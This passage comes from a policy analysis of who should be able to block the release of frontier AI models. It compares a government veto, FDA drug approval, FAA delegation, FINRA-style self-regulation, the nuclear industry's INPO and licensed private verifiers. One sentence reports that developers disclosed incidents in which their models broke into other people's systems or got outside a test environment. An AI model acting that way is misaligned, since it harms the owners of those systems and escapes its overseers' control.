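Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives Anthropic credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but expects the outcome to depend on the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may bring a case. The word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle. If Alder helped someone plan a biological attack, the preparations might take a year, and a judge could accept the evaluator's entire report and still find that the attack was not imminent. ARI's emergency test has the same problem, although its ordinary rules would catch many such models earlier.

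| Proposal | Who can stop a model | If the government does nothing | Check on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer cannot release the model | Court review under general law, unless the statute changes it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Commerce Secretary | The developer can probably release a model that meets the standards | Due process, which the sponsors promise |
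| ARI blueprint, emergency power | Named senior officials, then a judge | The order lapses after 72 hours | A quick court ruling and normal appeals |
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The developer can release the model | The judge decides before any block takes effect |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill sponsored by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban the deployment of an advanced system unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme and provided the required information. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no minimum score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming results. But it would deal with the problem of access, since a developer that kept the testers out could not legally deploy its model.

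States may also hold a veto. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer with federal approval might still have to satisfy California. This could delay some releases, but it would also make it harder for a friendly administration to let a dangerous model be released. The Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* would have overridden those state laws.

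### Approval paid for by the industry: medicines

The FDA shows that a regulator can take an industry's money and still refuse its products. Since 1992, companies have paid a fee when applying for approval of a new drug. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. This and other fees now pay for around two thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines.

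A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and cannot take its business to a more lenient American regulator. This avoids the shopping for lenient auditors that distorted Gujarat's pollution audits. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Companies therefore influence how fast the agency works, although they cannot buy a particular decision.

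The FDA's main goals are to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six. For most novel drugs, these periods start only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug does not automatically go on sale.

Reviews did get faster. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access had saved up to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had taken at most about 56,000. The estimate of years lost leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the comparison is still a good reason to recognize that delay harms patients as well as companies.

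The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
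| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs in question were. The odds of withdrawal would be about 0.0204 (0.02 ÷ 0.98) for the other drugs and 0.112 (5.5 times as high) for these. The interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare. In this example, it runs from 2.6% to 36%.

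In the same journal, FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline in their 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Downing, Shah and colleagues, who had no part in the earlier work, covered 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 were later withdrawn or received a new boxed warning or safety alert. Such events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the deadline (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

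So the effect is probably real but smaller than the first estimate, and its cause is less certain. Reviewers may hurry as the deadline approaches, or difficult drugs may take longest to review and also be riskier. Either way, an AI agency working to a deadline of weeks should expect to decide its hardest cases near the end. It should be able to extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and should re-examine models it approved at the last minute.

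### Approval by the manufacturer's employees: aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees examine designs and tests and make many of the findings on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees and decides on their promotion. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending the practice would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

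Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change or did not understand what it meant.

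By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House transportation committee report, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. FAA rules did not clearly require them to report it.

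The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound and that the MAX would not have been safer if the FAA had certified it without delegating. The FAA's own engineers might have missed the danger, since they had trouble understanding how MCAS worked with the rest of the aircraft. But Boeing employees had the ten-second result, which was exactly the sort of evidence those engineers needed.

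In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign them an FAA adviser. Manufacturers face penalties if they interfere with these employees or hide safety-critical information. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a new critical system.

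The new terms have not removed the pressure on employees who hold delegated authority. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations. It said that one such employee had found that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a colleague had then pressed the employee to sign it off so that Boeing could deliver it on time. That month the FAA also decided to let Boeing issue some final airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. This lets the FAA check Boeing's results against its inspectors' at little cost.

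An AI agency will probably have to delegate some testing to developers' staff too, because they know the models best. The 2020 law suggests conditions: the agency approves each person, protects them from their managers and has its own testers handle new or poorly understood dangers. The agency should also require delegated staff to report every relevant result. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would work for the government, which would avoid the conflict of interest over pay, but the government would have to find and pay enough of them.

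### The case against a government veto

A veto can do harm even if officials use it honestly. A developer that releases five models a year has an average of 73 days between releases, so a 30-day review would take up about 40% of that time unless it overlapped with the developer's own tests. A competitor in another country would not face that delay. Users would wait longer for a better medical assistant, and companies for a model that could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

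Officials may also not know enough to make good decisions. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent leader. An agency also has reason to be too cautious, because it will be blamed if it approves a model that then helps kill people, while those who die because it held back a model that would have saved them will probably never be identified. The FDA has been criticized for excessive caution for decades, and the criticism would apply at least as strongly to an AI agency whose tests are less well established than clinical trials.

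Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a recent example of the political objection. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In March 2026, as Axios reported, the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments normally use to keep untrustworthy suppliers, often foreign ones, out of sensitive systems.

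Anthropic challenged the designation and a parallel one made under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

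Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public under a supply-chain designation, so the designation is not a veto over release. But the same administration could hold a veto, and the appeals court's reasoning would weaken the position of any developer in a dispute with the administration. Every developer can influence its own models, and if that is enough to make a company a security risk, the government could largely choose which companies to penalise.

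Two Supreme Court decisions affect how far the law could restrain an official with a veto. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose after a federal agency told owners of herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, although the statute did not clearly require those owners to pay. Under a doctrine dating from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

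An AI law would therefore have to be explicit about the veto and any charge on developers. If Congress let an agency block "unacceptably dangerous" models without defining the phrase, a developer could argue in court that its model fell outside it, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's reading. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion to set the standard, and judges still defer to agencies on many factual questions, such as whether a test was sound.

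*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom the law protected from removal without cause. Gadinis reads the decision as putting almost every agency under the president's control. That would change little for the three bills, because a president could always dismiss a Commerce Secretary. It matters more for anyone who hoped to protect the veto by giving it to an independent commission with fixed terms. If Gadinis is right, such a commission could still have expert staff and open procedures, but the president could dismiss its members for blocking a model he or she wanted released.

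### Courts, deadlines and published reasons

Supporters of a government veto can reply that the alternative in 2026 is a veto without rules. A statute that limited this power could give developers more protection than they have now.

Courts are the most obvious limit on the veto, but they are slow. In the Pentagon litigation, the appeals court took about six months to rule, long enough for a busy developer to release two or three models. ARI's 72-hour limit and expedited hearing would help a great deal. Judges may also defer to the government when it cites national security, as the appeals court did. Judges are better able to decide whether an official followed a published rule than whether a model is dangerous, so court review works best if the law requires the agency to state in advance which results justify a block.

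Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a release by never deciding, and the evidence from medicines suggests that this is worth some loss of care in the review. The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on the danger. If the developer can switch the model off, allowing release after 60 days without a decision might be tolerable. If the developer wants to publish the weights, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, and the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision.

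If the government publishes its reasons, others can check whether it treats companies alike. If officials block a model that solves 23 of 40 problems and approve a competitor's that solves 24, the first developer has a strong case, but only if it can find out about the second decision. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed, so other developers learned nothing about how to avoid similar restrictions.

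Companies do not reliably publish the reasons themselves. The FDA kept its letters rejecting new drugs confidential for many years, until it began publishing them in 2025. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015), written by FDA staff, checked 61 of these letters against the companies' press releases. The press releases contained only 14% of the letters' statements about what was wrong, and in 11 cases the company issued no press release.

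An AI agency could not always do the same, because a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon might help someone make one. It could still publish the date of each decision, who made it, the threshold applied and whether the model passed. The developer's lawyers and the judge would need security clearances to see the rest. The agency should arrange these before the first dispute, because they can take months and a 72-hour order leaves no time to get them.

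## Worked example: an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA

Three of the leading developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violators, and the industry pays for all of it. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA closely, but the body the developers are planning would have no such supervisor.

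### How FINRA works

Congress created the SEC in 1934 and four years later let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and collects over $1 billion a year, largely through fees that depend on a firm's revenue, trading and staff. The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot escape a rule or a fee by resigning.

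FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Some seats are reserved for small firms, so the largest firms cannot take every industry seat. But the board itself appoints the public governors, and the SEC has no part in choosing them.

The SEC's influence comes from its legal powers:

- It must approve most new rules. It has 45 days to decide and can extend this to about 240, after which the rule takes effect automatically.
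- It can rewrite FINRA's rules itself.
- It hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished, and they can then go to a federal court.
- It inspects FINRA and can remove its officers for serious failures.
- It must reject a rule that burdens competition more than the law's purposes require.

An episode from the 1990s shows why those powers are useful. NASD then ran the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore almost always at least 25 cents a share. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

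The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers who dominated it. It censured the association, made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and required at least half its board to come from outside the industry. Without the SEC, NASD would have had little reason to fix the problem.

SEC supervision has not made FINRA reliable. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before it collapsed. The SEC had also suspected Stanford for years, and it missed Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite detailed tips. A public supervisor can correct a self-regulator that favours its members, but both can overlook the same danger.

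### From the June order to the Joint Commitment

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary review before release but did not create a standards body. It also dealt with the government's own cyber defences and with hiring. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order 17 months earlier.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "federally overseen" standards body like FINRA, funded mostly by industry, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and decide what scores make a model "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from. Models below that line would be exempt, which would spare most start-ups and universities.

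At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, work with the government's national laboratories on national security, and help developers deal with critical weaknesses found after release. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

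The idea was popular in the industry. Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it, and Fortune (2026) reported a week after Hassabis's essay that momentum was building. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body, a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration.

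Accounts of what happened next rely mostly on anonymous sources. People familiar with the matter told The Information that the White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. 李, whose article summarises that report, says the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan summarises the same report slightly differently, saying the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then apparently told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

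According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

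The name, the timetable and nearly every detail of the design come from the anonymous sources in The Information's report of 24 September. According to that report, the tentatively named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting safety incidents and work out how developers should carry out promises they had already made. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

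The planners had also discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. They had not yet contacted some of the people on the list, so the names are better evidence of the kind of standing the founders want than of who will run the body.

Five days later the White House reached its own agreement with major AI developers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses the title under which Trump published it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its two pages, one of them for signatures, set out the four layers of company controls and audits described earlier. Developers promise to monitor models for cyber, biological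 and chemical dangers during training and after release, and to prevent them from breaking into other people's systems. The last promise came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had done so or had got outside a test environment.

Mascellino reports that the signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed, so the Joint Commitment has wider support than the Authority. But it is much less demanding, and Meta and Nvidia could use its regular meetings to resist stricter standards.

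### The functions with and without a public supervisor

| Function | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing technical protocols | FINRA drafts rules; the SEC approves most of them | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The Authority, with no public approval |
| Setting thresholds: scope | Federal law decides which firms must join | The body, through benchmark scores | The Authority; membership rules undecided |
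| Setting thresholds: admission | FINRA decides whether a firm is fit to join; the SEC sets how much capital it needs | The body, by implication, since it writes the test that models must pass | Not described |
| Evaluating | FINRA's examiners; the SEC also inspects brokers | The body, federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Outside evaluators, and possibly the Authority |
| Holding the veto | FINRA can suspend or expel a firm, subject to SEC review | Nobody at first; later a failed test would keep a model off the US market | Not described; by law the developer still decides |
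| Supervising the evaluators | The SEC inspects FINRA | An unnamed federal overseer | The Authority accredits auditors, and nobody supervises the Authority |
| Paying | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly the industry | Not described; presumably the founders |

In the Alder example, the outside evaluator got the model to solve 23 problems, when 20 should hold it back. Under the final version of Hassabis's plan, the developer could not deploy Alder in the United States until it passed. In the voluntary stage, the developer could release Alder despite the result. Under the Authority, releasing Alder might break a promise to fellow members, who could criticise or expel the developer, but Alder would still be on sale.

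A stockbroker that FINRA expels normally has to stop doing business with the public, but only because a statute makes membership compulsory. Competitors cannot create that obligation by agreeing among themselves.

Removing the SEC would also take away some of FINRA's legal protection. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on when to sell their products or whom to exclude. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut off their direct telephone lines to him without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the court shielded exchange members' fixed commissions from antitrust suits because the SEC supervised them. Three AI companies that agreed to postpone their models would be much closer to the 1963 case. A court might not accept safety as a defence,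 so the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions probably needs government backing.

### What supporters can say for it

Hassabis argues that a testing body needs a lot of money to attract first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale computing. The industry has the money and most of the researchers. Some of the Authority's planners reportedly doubt that CAISI has the resources for the tests that frontier models now need.

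A private body could also change its tests faster than an agency. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates, but the SEC alone may take 240 days to approve a FINRA rule. Congress has partly solved this delay by letting certain FINRA rules, mostly routine ones, take effect as soon as they are filed. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI law could do the same for technical protocols, so that a new test for biological risk would apply at once and a public agency could still stop it if it was bad.

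The 30-day review looks manageable too. With 25 releases a year, as in the levy example, and a full 30 days for each review, the average number of models under review at any moment is

25 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.05.

If releases fell at random, five or more reviews would overlap on about 6% of days. The real figure would be higher because developers tend to respond to one another's releases with their own. A body with three or four full testing teams could probably cope if it could borrow staff in busy months.

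The best argument for the Authority is that Congress has not acted. A standards body that opens early in 2027 could agree on a common way to report incidents and a minimum standard for auditors while legislators are still negotiating. The auditor standard would also answer one of Desai's questions about the White House accord. A later regulator could adopt the parts that worked.

The private body could become the reason not to create a regulator. When the accord was signed, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public worry. The same three companies helped found the forum in 2023, and developers still have no common protocol.

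### Would it be independent?

Hassabis promises independent experts on the board but does not say whether they would be a majority, who would appoint them, or whether they could work for a developer before or after serving. FINRA's public majority originated in a scandal and an order from the SEC. The Authority would have to adopt a public majority voluntarily, and its founders could later change the rule.

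The Authority's funding would be even less secure than the voluntary clearinghouse's. FINRA could lose any one of its 3,000 members with little effect on its budget, but if three founders split the Authority's costs equally, the departure of one would remove a third of the budget. That would give each founder influence over the Authority. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wanted to separate specifications, infrastructure and evaluation partly to limit this kind of influence.

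Neutral advisers are hard to find in such a small field. The reported list of possible scientific advisers includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation board and also advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well, but the Authority would accredit evaluators such as METR and hold OpenAI to its standards, so each would have to stay out of some of its main decisions.

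Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical, according to Stan. Gadinis is more hopeful about private standards, but the Authority, as reported, resembles the accountants' self-run committee in his history more than the independent board that replaced it.

### Barriers to competitors

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the founders, so it has its own interest in the matter, and self-interest on both sides makes the question hard to settle privately.

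Companies have used standards bodies to exclude rivals before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Makers of steel conduit argued that plastic was a fire risk, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the leading steel company was liable under antitrust law, even though the association's rules allowed everything the steel makers did.

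Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, have the most to fear. Suppose the Authority required every developer to monitor how people use a model and to switch it off in an emergency. Google could comply, but a developer that had published its weights could not, because other people would be running the copies. The rule would exclude open-weight models without mentioning them, though it might be right for a very dangerous model. An outsider would need to check whether the founders had evidence of danger or had simply made their existing practices the rule.

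Costs can exclude smaller companies too. A contribution of $6 million a year, the figure from the levy example, is 0.03% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 12% for one that earns $50 million. Charging by revenue, as FINRA partly does, would mostly remove this problem. Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis proposes, would also help.

According to 李, the planners do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though their models could come under the standards if they became capable enough. This partly answers the objection, because companies outside the scheme would not have to pay for it. But leaving them out would also let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic settle the rules before the companies most likely to disagree joined. Hassabis's seats for open-source representatives would offer better protection if those representatives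 had enough votes to affect decisions. An outside agency with the SEC's duty to reject unnecessary burdens on competition would be better still. A lawsuit can compensate an excluded company, but the plastic-conduit case took eight years.

### Is FINRA the right thing to copy?

Londono wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that tends to distrust new regulators. Londono considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There are several reasons to doubt that the FINRA model can resolve them.

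FINRA mostly checks whether firms have followed known rules. An examiner can compare a broker's records with what a customer bought and decide whether the broker lied. Decades of complaints and court cases also show examiners what fraud usually looks like. An AI evaluator, by contrast, has to judge what a new model might let people do after its release, and experienced evaluators can disagree about that.

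The harms also differ. A bad broker usually hurts a limited number of customers, and cheated investors can recover money through FINRA's arbitration system, so FINRA can do useful work by punishing firms afterwards. Punishment afterwards would be of little use for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Hassabis's compulsory test would be much closer to medicines regulation than to FINRA, which does not approve each product before brokers sell it.

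FINRA's powers are also being challenged in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot wield that much government power without supervision. If Congress ever made the Authority's tests compulsory, a developer that failed one could bring the same challenge. The obvious defence would be a real right of review by a public agency.

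### The nuclear industry's INPO

The strongest precedent for developers policing one another comes from nuclear power. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

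About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators at work. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO gives the grade to the company's chief executive, and chief executives have heard one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer charges more for a plant with a poor grade and requires its members to belong to INPO.

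The companies, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, also share the cost of one another's failures. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator must help pay the rest, up to a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

By the industry's figures, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to one or fewer by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the decline cannot be attributed to INPO alone.

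INPO's influence depended on the NRC in at least one important case. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a blunt letter condemning the operating company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Rees argued that INPO could press its worst performers largely because the NRC might otherwise step in.

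Peers can also be wrong. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The plant had a good reputation, and both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports private, which encourages plant staff to be candid but prevents the public from checking its work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

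| Condition behind INPO | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Every operator belongs | No. The Authority has three founders, and its planners do not expect Meta to be covered at first |
| Companies open their plants to one another's engineers | Not to competitors. Some developers give outside evaluators deep access by choice |
| A poor grade costs money | No. No insurer ties a frontier developer's premiums to a common grade |
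| One company's accident hurts the others | Partly. A disaster could bring harsh laws for all, but a smaller failure may send customers to a rival |
| A regulator can shut a bad performer down | Partly. The government has suspended a model through export controls, but without a published safety standard |
| Inspectors know what good performance looks like | Only for some matters, such as security and record-keeping |

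Competition is probably the most awkward difference between the nuclear and AI industries. In 1979 most American nuclear companies were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could learn a Pennsylvania plant's methods without helping an employer take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see training methods that are very valuable to a competitor. The Authority would therefore need permanent inspectors of its own who accepted limits on joining a developer afterwards.

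This problem is worse in a small group. If a randomly chosen competitor led each inspection, a company in a group of five would have a one-in-four chance of being inspected next by the company it had just graded, compared with one in 24 in a group of 25. With only a few members, each company has good reason to go easy on the others or to retaliate.

The oil industry has tried to copy INPO under similar difficulties. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the presidential commission recommended an oil-industry safety institute modelled on INPO, but noted that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators and guard their technology. It wanted the institute kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group. AI developers could avoid this mistake by barring the Authority from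 lobbying and keeping their policy staff off its board.

The Authority's founders cannot create a government regulator to supervise it. The SEC existed before Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves, and the NRC was almost five years old when INPO opened. The Authority would start before its regulator existed. Its founders could prepare for a supervisor by publishing every standard with the reasons and dissenting views, keeping records that an agency could later inspect, and agreeing now to accept public review of their rules. They could also ask Congress to make membership compulsory, which would bind the companies that have stayed out and end the founders' own freedom to leave.

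## Worked example: licensed private verifiers

Developers could instead choose among several government-licensed private overseers. Hadfield and Clark proposed this in 2023 and called it a regulatory market. Hadfield was a law professor who also worked with OpenAI, and Clark had co-founded Anthropic.

### How a regulatory market works

In this design, the government chooses the result it wants. This might be a number, such as the share of fraudulent payments that banks approve, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the result. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which can set rules, check whether its clients follow them and penalise those that do not.

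This division leaves decisions about acceptable risk to elected governments and gives specialists the technical work that officials struggle to do.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete mainly because they expect competition to encourage investment in better methods. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples its clients' transactions. They doubt that the public sector would build such tools. They also think that competition can help balance innovation against accountability, and that one regulator could be licensed by many countries. They do not claim that the model suits every case.

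Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. According to AI Frontiers, Ball compares the arrangement to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. These proposals call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs), or verifiers for short.

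Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. It thinks the law should set one public standard and let verifiers improve their methods, and that the government should revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

This all depends on what verifiers compete on. Much of the harm from a bad verification falls on people other than the developer, so a developer may prefer the verifier that charges and objects least unless the law gives it a reason to want a better one.

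### California: from a liability shield to a voluntary scheme

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and legislators rewrote it several times.

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, California's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This defence was broader than Ball's shield, which covered only misuse by customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

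The attorney general would have to designate at least one certifier and could not change a certifier's plan. Each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers.

The bill then changed in stages:

- **April 2025:** McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could present evidence that it had not.
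- **January 2026:** The bill now gave a new state commission the job of designating verifiers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits in its summary, although its cost estimate still mentions the presumption.
- **July 2026:** The commission would also write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they had done more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have all the expertise this required.
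- **August 2026:** The final text dropped the commission and both sets of standards.

The Senate accepted the bill's final text on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to the legislative record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers had wrongly written in August that the bill had failed. A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, confirms the signing. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

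By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers may pay verifiers market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. This rule has the same limits as Apollo's.

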